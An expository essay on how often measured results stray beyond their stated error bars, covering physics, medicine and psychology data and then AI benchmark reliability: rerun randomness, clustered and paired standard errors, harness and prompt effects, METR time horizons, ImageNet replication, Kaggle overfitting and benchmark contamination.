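Shlyakhter's model has an exponential tail, so at large deviations each further standard error cuts the remaining probability by a constant factor. A Student-t distribution has a heavier tail, so the choice between them matters most for the largest errors. In *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*, Hanson examined 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles. Their typical deviation from the accepted values was about twice the stated standard error. A Student-t distribution with ν = 2.6 ± 0.9 fitted them better than a normal curve, with odds of about 55,000 to 1 in its favor. Without one measurement of the neutron's lifetime, which was 9.5 standard errors from the accepted value, the odds fell to 42 to 1.

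Bailey's much larger study covers 41,000 measurements of about 3,200 quantities, each measured independently at least five times, and compares every pair of results on the same quantity. The medical data come from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools clinical trials, and the particle and nuclear data come from standard reference tables. Bailey also included interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or a divided archaeological sample. The laboratories don't know the expected value or each other's results, so they can't adjust their results towards an agreed answer.

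Of the many curves Bailey tried, Student-t distributions fitted best by far. The probability density at a deviation of z is

S(z) = Γ((ν + 1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) × σ√(νπ)) × (1 + (z/σ)²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and everything before the last bracket is a constant that makes the total probability 1. σ sets the width of the central part, and would be 1 if the uncertainties were correct and the errors normal. ν controls the tail. At large distances, the share of results beyond z falls roughly as 1/z^ν, so with ν = 2, about a quarter of the results beyond a given distance are also beyond twice that distance. Under the normal curve, fewer than one in a million of the results beyond three standard errors are also beyond six.

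In the table, each percentage is the share of comparisons in which two results differ by more than that many combined standard errors.

| Field | Measurements (quantities) | ν | σ | Beyond 1 | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory | 14,097 (617) | 1.64 | 1.62 | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 (1,437) | 1.99 | 0.90 | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
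| Particle physics | 8,469 (864) | 2.75 | 1.05 | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 5,580 (310) | 3.30 | 1.18 | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Fundamental constants | 320 (7) | 1.81 | 0.89 | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Normal curve | – | ∞ | 1 | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

In nuclear physics, 38% of differences exceed one combined standard error, not far above the 32% that correct uncertainties would give. Bailey also estimated σ for individual measurements rather than pairs, and got about 1 for medicine and 0.7 to 0.8 for physics. So researchers usually judged the size of their ordinary errors fairly well, and physicists may have been too cautious. The stated uncertainties mainly underestimate how often large deviations occur. In particle physics, limits must be 3.7 combined standard errors, rather than 1.96, to contain 95% of the differences.

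The interlaboratory results are the worst. Some of the laboratories were commercial ones doing routine analyses, but carelessness does not fully explain the misses. When national laboratories compared important measurement standards, 13% of differences still exceeded three combined standard errors and 6.2% exceeded five. Michael Thompson and Stephen Ellison used the term "dark uncertainty" for uncertainty that the listed sources of error don't account for but that is needed to explain how widely results scatter. In six of the 28 comparisons they studied, the observed scatter was more than five times what the stated uncertainties implied.

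The medical figures have to be read differently, because two trials of the same drug may not measure the same quantity. Patients and outcome definitions differ between trials. The largest inconsistency in the medical data concerns fever after two types of whooping-cough vaccine, and Bailey thinks it probably reflects different populations and different ways of defining and reporting minor side effects. The medical analyses had an average I² of about 40%, which corresponds to a Birge ratio of about 1.3. Some of that excess scatter comes from real differences between patients rather than errors in the trials.

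New medical studies are also often less precise than the best earlier one. The median ratio of the best earlier uncertainty to the new one is 0.62, compared with 2.0 in nuclear physics. At a ratio of 0.62, about 30% of new medical results would fall outside the earlier study's 95% interval by chance alone. Bailey's figures allow for this because they use z_both, which includes both studies' uncertainties.

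Psychology has a similar record. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 studies, and Bailey could calculate a deviation for 87 of them. The original and repeat results differed by more than two combined standard errors in 27 cases (31%), and by more than five in two cases. Selective publication exaggerates many original results. Bailey found that it could not explain the two largest deviations if the errors were normally distributed, but two cases are weak evidence.

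### Why large errors survive

The obvious explanations do not account for the heavy tails. If a researcher understates every uncertainty by the same factor, the deviations follow a wider normal curve, not a heavy-tailed one. Selective publication cannot easily produce the largest deviations either, since journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false result at five standard errors. The tails are also heavy in recent work. In the interlaboratory data, 93% of measurements were less than 16 years old, and dropping everything from before 2000 did not lighten the tails in most fields. Researchers do no better on quantities that attract more attention, such as the fundamental constants, which have some of the heaviest tails.

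In Bailey's explanation, researchers look for mistakes by measuring the quantity at different times, with different instruments or under different assumptions, and comparing the results. If the results scatter more than the stated uncertainties allow, the researchers look for the cause and either correct the error or widen the uncertainty to include it. If the results agree, the researchers publish them.

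Researchers publish an underestimated uncertainty when their results agree by luck. Suppose they make N independent measurements whose real errors are t times as large as they believe. In Bailey's model, they miss the problem if χ², calculated from their stated uncertainties, is below about N − 1. The next table applies this rule to t = 5 and t = 10.

| Independent measurements | Chance of missing errors 5 times as large as stated | Chance of missing errors 10 times as large |
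|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 8% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 0.000002% |

The chance of missing a large error falls roughly as 1/t^(N−1), where t is the size of the error and N is the number of measurements. Doubling the size of an error only halves the chance of missing it when there are two measurements, but cuts it to about a sixteenth when there are five. The slow decline when N is small produces a heavy tail.

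The tail also depends on how common large errors are before anyone checks for them. If the share of possible errors larger than t falls as 1/t^α, the published deviations come close to a Student-t distribution with

ν = N − 1 + α

A ν of 2 could therefore arise from an α of 1 and only two independent measurements. Researchers often run more than two checks, but the checks share equipment, theory, methods and people, so they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

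The model fits the shape of the data, but Bailey inferred the small number of effective checks from the tails instead of counting the checks in each study. The assumption about α rests partly on an analogy with other complicated systems, whose failures also follow power laws. The exponents are about 2 to 3 for software errors, 1.5 to 2 for electricity grid failures and 0.7 for the severity of nuclear accidents. Shlyakhter's model and Bailey's both let the true standard error vary around the stated one, but only Bailey's explains the pattern.

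### Two errors that researchers traced

In 1996 a team at Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, reported a value of Newton's gravitational constant that differed from the accepted one by 50 standard errors. It took eight years to find the cause, a plausible but wrong assumption about a device that applied an electrostatic torque. Even with the uncertainty multiplied by ten, a 95% interval would have missed the accepted value. When Bailey removed the gravitational constant from the data on fundamental constants, ν rose from 1.8 to 3.2, so this one quantity accounts for much of the heavy tail in those data.

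The other error grew slowly. For some years, several half-lives of radioactive nuclei measured at NIST had disagreed with results from elsewhere. Measurements on other equipment had revealed an error but not its cause. Investigators eventually found that a ring used to position the samples had been slipping for 35 years.

Many discrepancies are never explained. NIST once brought in a new team to check every part of an experiment that had given a discordant value for Planck's constant. The team did not find the cause, though later measurements by the same group agreed with others. Other discrepancies are plain blunders. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 units with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31.

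### Dropped data and shared methods

Shlyakhter excluded every pair with a deviation above 10 standard errors, to keep major mistakes out of the data. For physical measurements, this probably had little effect on the share of deviations above two or four standard errors. Bailey's data had no such limit, and only 0.4% of particle-physics comparisons and 0.9% of nuclear ones had deviations above 10.

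The same rule affected the population forecasts far more. Shlyakhter kept 114 of 164 countries. If the other 50 all failed the limit, about 30% of the projections missed by more than ten standard errors and were left out of the analysis. The fitted u of 3 would then describe only the better forecasts, so it may not account for the worst cases when an auditor applies it to new projections.

Monwhea Jeng's earlier particle-physics study, which dropped the most discordant 20% of its data, applied nearly the same method as Bailey's to 53,322 pairs of results for 315 quantities. The remaining deviations seemed to fall off exponentially, but those beyond about five standard errors were still more common than an exponential curve predicts.

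Bailey's data have a weakness that works in the same direction. Physics results published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, which suggests that physicists share methods or stop looking for mistakes once they get the expected answer. The medical data show no such pattern. If physicists' results are drawn towards one another, the differences between them are smaller than their true errors. The low σ for individual physics measurements might come from this or from caution, and the data don't show which.

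The interlaboratory comparisons remove the influence of expected answers but not of shared methods. Laboratories usually measure at about the same time with the best standard technique, so an error in the technique affects them all. Researchers working to redefine the kilogram found some errors of this kind when a new method of counting silicon atoms gave results inconsistent with earlier ones from watt balances, which measure mass electrically. Bailey therefore treats the observed tails as a lower limit. That limit is less certain for medicine, where some of the scatter comes from real differences between patients.

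### What the best laboratories achieved

Bailey examined how far skill and care could reduce the tails by selecting the six national laboratories that had reported the most measurements of physical standards, such as length, mass and electrical quantities. Their 575 measurements of 156 quantities gave a ν of 9.9, with a standard error of 2.6. At a ν of 10, about 1.3% of differences exceed three combined standard errors, compared with 7.5% in particle physics as a whole. About 0.05% exceed five, still roughly a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution.

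These laboratories share their methods and compare results regularly, which reduces disagreement but can also hide an error they all make. The same six laboratories did less well on harder materials, with ν falling to 2.1 for measurements of mercury in salmon, industrial pollutants in sediment and chromium in steel.

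## Benchmark scores when the same test is run again

Repeating a physics measurement usually takes a second instrument or laboratory, but anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark on it. The score still changes between runs. The usual error bars include the variation that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but they leave out the effects of prompt wording, the harness, the evaluator's other choices and the method of analysis.

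### Randomness in the answers

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. On AIME'24, a 30-question competition exam where each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, scores varied by up to 15 points between runs.

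The usual standard error is large enough to cover the variation in scores when the same test is run again. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For one run at that score, √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of 8.3 points, which is larger because the formula also covers the choice of questions. The 95% interval is ±16 points, and two runs on the same questions should differ by more than 16 points less than 2% of the time.

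Many results come without an error bar. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, informally searched psychology papers that reported how well language models classify text and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. The developer's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that most comparisons on AIME 2025 use a single run, and that even two sets of five runs may give different results. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

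Averaging over runs makes it easy to report the wrong error bar. After ten runs, the randomness in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's answers contributes 4.8/√10 = 1.5 points to the standard error, which is the right figure for performance on those 30 questions. The choice of questions still contributes 6.7 points, so the standard error for performance on similar questions is 6.9 points, more than four times as large.

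Miller avoids this by first averaging the scores on each question's answers, then calculating the standard error from those averages. In the earlier example of evenly spread chances of success, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half.

Testers can also reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature setting that controls it, but Miller advises against doing so for this purpose. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero turns every chance of success into 0 or 1, which triples the variance from the choice of questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues also saw accuracy vary by up to 15 points as they changed the temperature from 0 to 1, and a standard error calculated at one temperature doesn't include that variation.

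### Clustered and paired standard errors

Miller's clustered standard error allows for related questions, such as those about the same passage in DROP, by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j within a group, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If answers within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

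The size of the correction depends on the benchmark. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for an Anthropic model, and grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, grouping questions by passage raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

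For comparing two models on the same questions, Miller recommends a paired standard error:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so r is usually positive and the paired figure is smaller. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 76% on the same 500 questions. Without pairing, the difference has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the 4-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and the gap becomes 2.2 standard errors.

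Even with pairing, detecting small differences takes many questions. Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, assuming evenly spread scores, no randomness in the answers and a correlation (r) of 0.5. But those assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not the 1/9 Miller uses, so about 730 questions would be enough.

### Nominal and actual coverage

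These formulas assume that the average score follows a normal curve, which is only roughly true on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 benchmark results from models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the clustered and paired formulas also missed the true value too often on small tests.

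The usual 95% intervals are less reliable when scores are high. In Anglin's simulations, they often covered the true value less than 90% of the time when accuracy was high and the sample had fewer than 50 items, and coverage sometimes fell to 60% or below. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 36% chance of getting every question right on a 20-question test. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true value, which means coverage in this case can't be higher than 64%.

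Both studies found that the Wilson interval, an older formula that pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, performs well on small samples. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. Anglin also recommends the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two right and two wrong answers to the results before applying the usual formula.

Having few groups of related questions can make an interval less reliable than having few questions does. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each problem from a template. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied. When each problem came from a different template, the usual 95% interval covered the model's score on the whole pool 99% of the time. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it covered that score 51%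 of the time, because the scores varied more than three times as much between tests while the interval stayed about as wide.

Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as a clustered standard error, raised coverage only to 85%. Ten templates contain too little information about how much templates differ. Qiu instead took that information from other questions and multiplied the usual interval by

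√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

where V is the number of problems per template and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between templates. With V = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the interval becomes 2.77 times as wide. On the tests that used several problems per template, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. It did not work for every kind of score: when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

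All the intervals in the table have a nominal coverage of 95%.

| Study | Test | Interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues | 100 independent questions | Usual | 92.5% |
| Anglin | Fewer than 50 items, high accuracy | Usual | Often under 90%, sometimes 60% or less |
| Anglin | 20 people with about 30 texts each | Agresti-Coull, adjusted for clustering | 93.0% |
| Anglin | 20 people with about 30 texts each | The same, also adjusted for the small number of people | 94.7% |
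| Qiu | 100 problems from 10 templates | Usual | 51% |
| Qiu | 100 problems from 10 templates | Resampling whole templates | 85% |
| Qiu | 40 programming tasks from one code repository | Usual | 83% |
| Qiu | 40 programming tasks from one code repository | Resampling whole repositories | 0% |

The last row has only one repository, so resampling repositories always returns the same 40 tasks and the interval has no width.

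### Prompt wording

Testers usually put every question to the model in the same format, so any effect of that format is a systematic error. The usual error bars don't include this error, and neither do the clustered and paired versions.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with three prompt formats: a mathematics prompt in the model's own chat format, the chat format alone, and the bare question. Models trained to follow instructions scored consistently lower without the chat format. Some models without that training may do better on the bare question, so no single format gives a fair comparison of all the models.

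Changing only the prompt's wording seems to matter less, at least when scores are averaged over many versions. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed the scores of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 versions of the prompt. The average scores were precise enough to separate the models clearly, and the results were similar with only 57 versions. But a stable average doesn't show that a single-prompt score is reliable. Most testers use one version, and the error from choosing it at random is ten times the error of an average over 100.

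### The harness

The harness can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places AI systems in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's operator, the ARC Prize Foundation, describes two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

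OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter in November 2026, a result that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes to the "special test setup". It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An ordinary error bar would not have covered a gap this large. Even if the test had only 50 independent tasks, each marked right or wrong, the standard error at 70.3% would be 6.5 points, and the gap would be 4.6 standard errors.

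The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown an even larger gap, scoring 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the standard run used the maximum reasoning effort and the adapter run used a high setting. Extra effort is therefore unlikely to explain the adapter run's better score. The adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

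ARC Prize labels each score with the harness used, so both of its figures can be right. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", which presents the score as a property of the model. If the score is read that way, the effect of the harness is a systematic error.

It is less clear which of the two scores is further from the model's ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as puzzling for a system that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the score. The higher score would be more useful to a customer whose software does both, and the lower one to someone comparing developers under identical conditions.

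Other differences in software and hardware usually have smaller effects. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models on AIME'24 in two evaluation frameworks and averaged three runs for each score. One model scored 26.6% in both frameworks, while s1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. That 4.5-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, given how much s1.1-7B's score varies between runs, so it could be chance.

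In one study, the same models were run on five computer clusters, and a model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between clusters. If each score was an average of ten runs, as in most of the study, randomness in the answers alone would typically put 3 to 6 points between the highest and lowest of five scores. The hardware may have contributed, but probably less than the full 8 points.

### Who runs the test

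An independent evaluator may change several settings at once. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings behind published AIME'24 scores for 21 models. Developers used at least seven evaluation frameworks, set temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and averaged scores over one to 64 runs. An error bar calculated under one set of choices doesn't include the variation between different sets.

When the researchers retested small models under one procedure, AIME'24 scores were substantially lower than the developers had reported. The researchers had tuned the settings for each model, so a poorly chosen temperature is unlikely to explain the drop. Some developers may have published the best of several runs or versions, which would explain part of the drop.

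The retest confirmed only some of the claimed improvements. The OpenRS paper had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks for three models trained further from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. In the retest, the three models beat the original on AIME'24 by only 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, kept a clear lead of 8.3 points. Models trained on worked solutions written by stronger models also showed consistent gains.

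This is good evidence that developers' scores for small mathematics models in early 2025 were too high. It doesn't give a breach rate, because the comparison uses the developers' scores without their intervals. It also provides little evidence about the largest commercial models, which the study did not test.

### The method of analysis

A model's time horizon can change without any new answers from the model, because it depends on how the tester fits the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' time horizons. The mistake was a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow.

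METR then tried other reasonable analyses, concentrating on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest time horizon at the time. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public cut its time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The large drop came almost entirely from a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

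The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR found that counting every task under 15 minutes as a success would lower Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though a model with those results would be better. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the point of 50% success to longer tasks. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% time horizon by up to 35%.

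The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this error might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

METR's intervals do not explicitly include errors in the curve or the human times, but they are wide enough, often a factor of two in each direction, to contain most of the alternative results. A factor of two around 12 hours gives a range of 6 to 24 hours, which contains the 7 hours 11 minutes from private tasks alone. If the private-task estimate also uses a different curve and the correction for human times, it can be as low as 5 hours 9 minutes, which is outside that range. It would be inside an interval that extended down by a factor of 2.6, as the old one for Claude Opus 4.5 did.

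This counts in METR's favour, since a reader who considered the whole interval would seldom have been misled. But the test is lenient, because METR built the intervals to allow for a different sample of tasks, and most of these analyses reused the same tasks and attempts. The alternatives also mostly lowered recent models' 50% time horizons, whereas random errors would have raised about as many as they lowered. An auditor who accepts the alternatives should therefore lower the estimate as well as consider widening the interval.

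### Why rankings break more easily than scores

The ranking of models can change even when each score stays well inside its interval. Suppose two models have true scores of 80% and 79%, and each answers a separate set of 500 questions. The difference between their measured scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the weaker model comes out ahead about a third of the time. Each model's interval still covers its true score about 95% of the time. Adding more models with similar scores creates more chances for a swap.

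Single runs can also rank two models wrongly when the gap between them is larger. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B was clear after ten runs, but scores varied so much between runs that a single run of each would put the weaker model ahead about 15% of the time.

A change that raises or lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect the ranking. But harnesses and prompt formats often help some models more than others, which can change the ranking even on a very large test.

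Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a confidence interval for each model's rank by comparing it with every other model. Its best plausible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The intervals depend heavily on what they treat as the sample. Each model had 570,000 marked answers (57 subjects, 100 questions and 100 prompts), and treating them all as independent gave every model an almost certain rank.

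That ranking applies only to those subjects, questions and prompts. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the average scores stayed the same, but the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have been fourth. In virology, hardly any of the differences between models were significant. A reader choosing a model for a new subject needs the wider intervals, and should also ask whether the difference is large enough to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a minimum difference, such as 2 points, before ranking one model above another.

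### The cases together

The table lists the main cases, which are hand-picked and so can't be used to estimate a breach rate. For METR's results, the intervals and z_old assume a factor of two in each direction, on a logarithmic scale. "Not scored" means the comparison used results without intervals.

| Case | First result | Later result | Interval | z | Breach? | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
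| GPT-6.2 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | 70.3% | – | – | Not scored | Harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | – | – | Not scored | Harness and reasoning effort |
| s1.1-7B, AIME'24 | 22.2% | 17.7% | – | – | Not scored | Evaluation framework |
| OpenRS models, gain over the original model | 10% to 15% on several benchmarks | 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME'24 | – | – | Not scored; gain not confirmed | Evaluator |
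| DeepScaleR, gain over the original model | Improvement reported | 8.3 points on AIME'24 | – | – | Not scored; gain confirmed | Evaluator |
| Recent time horizons, largest correction | Original estimate | 20% lower | Factor of 2 | −0.6 | No | Curve fitting |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min | 6 to 24 h | −1.4 | No | Tasks included |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest combined estimate | 11 h 59 min | 5 h 9 min | 6 to 24 h | −2.4 | Undecided; depends on the exact lower limit | Tasks, curve and human times |

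## Benchmark scores on new or corrected questions

Rerunning a benchmark with another harness or random seed leaves its questions unchanged, so it cannot reveal faults in them. Researchers look for such faults by writing new questions by the original method, correcting the answer key, or comparing test scores with results from real use. In these checks, some scores changed by many times their stated uncertainty, usually because the new material came from a different pool.

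### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to measure how well programs recognise objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set using the original method. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

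PNASNet, the best model on the old test, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its original 95% interval ran from 82.5% to 83.2%. The old test had 50,000 photographs and the new one 10,000, which gives standard errors of 0.17 and 0.45 points:

- z_old = (72.2 − 82.9)/0.17 = −63
- z_both = (72.2 − 82.9)/√(0.17² + 0.45²) = −22

The old interval would have had to be about 32 times as wide to include the new score. The team repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, and scores fell by 3 to 15 points. At least 65 ImageNet models and 31 CIFAR-10 models scored outside their old intervals. But all the models for each dataset were tested on the same new images, so an auditor should count at most two independent cases, not 96.

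Chance cannot explain drops of this size. The results also count against overfitting to the test, even though researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost a decade. Each point gained on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If the later gains had come from tuning, it would have brought less than one point. Recht and colleagues concede that this doesn't exclude overfitting that lowered every model's score on the new test by about the same amount.

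Their own explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. They made three test sets from one pool of candidates, varying only the selection frequency, which is the share of crowd workers who agreed that a photograph matched its label. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for the original test set.

| Average selection frequency of the new test set | Average change in accuracy |
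|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The 11 to 14 point drop comes from the first row, which matches the original most closely.

Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how harder images affect scores. If a model has skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

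where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x. Making the images harder, with the same spread of difficulty, then lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every model. The published scores fit this well. For the eight ImageNet models in the paper's main table, whose old accuracies run from 35% to 83%, the drop on that scale is always between 0.31 and 0.36. A nearly uniform shift also explains why the ranking of the models hardly changed.

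Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, agree that the new photographs were harder but trace most of the difference to the matching procedure. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so its measured selection frequency was noisy. The original test set had already been filtered for clear photographs, while the Flickr candidates included many unclear ones. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have scored above its true frequency by chance than an original photograph with the same measurement. The paper compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

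When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop. That remainder is roughly ten times the half-width of a typical original interval, so the original intervals fail to cover the new result with or without the correction. The correction also shows that a later result can have a large systematic error, which an auditor who treats that result as the truth will wrongly attribute to the earlier one.

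### New questions from the same pool

The machine-learning competition site Kaggle provides a cleaner test of overfitting. It randomly splits each competition's test data into a public part, on which contestants can check their scores repeatedly, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Both parts normally come from the same pool.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, 34 of which used plain accuracy. In 29 of those 34, the average gap was within about two points, and the gaps were roughly symmetric around zero. In the worst of the five exceptions, the split was not random, so the private data came from a different pool. Three others had only 90 to 400 examples in the public set, the private set or both, and the fifth took all its test data from the brain recordings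 of seven people.

A gap of only a point or so can still be several standard errors. In Allstate's competition to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public data than on the private data. With about 60,000 public and 139,000 private examples and accuracy near 55%, the difference has a standard error of 0.24 points, so z_both is about −4. Roelofs and colleagues found this pattern more widely, with gaps among the top submissions often larger than expected by chance. Picking submissions by their public score selects the best result, which here led to a drop of about one point, compared with a drop of more than ten on the new ImageNet.

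A contestant can fall further than that in rank. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson, the leading team on the public data finished eighth on the private data. The contest used a scoring rule that the study by Roelofs and colleagues did not cover. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, ranks them against private leaderboards because its developers had seen submissions overfit to the public ones.

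The Kaggle results support using the ordinary interval, with a small allowance for selection, when the new test items are drawn from the same pool. The ImageNet results don't support using it for a new pool, even one carefully built to match the old one.

### Training on the test questions

A language model's training data may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. The model's score is then a less reliable measure of how well it would answer new questions.

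SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source projects. A model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 used 15 turns per task to try to extract memorized details from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Google's model did this when given only the task's identifier.

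GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. This is a better clue to how much memory raised its score than evidence that it remembered a task. In one of the 31, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which software version had introduced it. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to the score, more than three times the standard error of a score near 80%. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the 31 may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

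Models can also score well on new questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web search and 46 without it, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The team knew of no public answers at the time, but some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own problems, so leaks are possible. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Unlike memorised benchmark answers, knowledge of the literature would also help with new problems.

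### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises a test's share of wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, each accepted only if leading models had failed it. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, that models get 80% of the sound questions right, and that they never match a wrong key. Then 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones pass the filter, and the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

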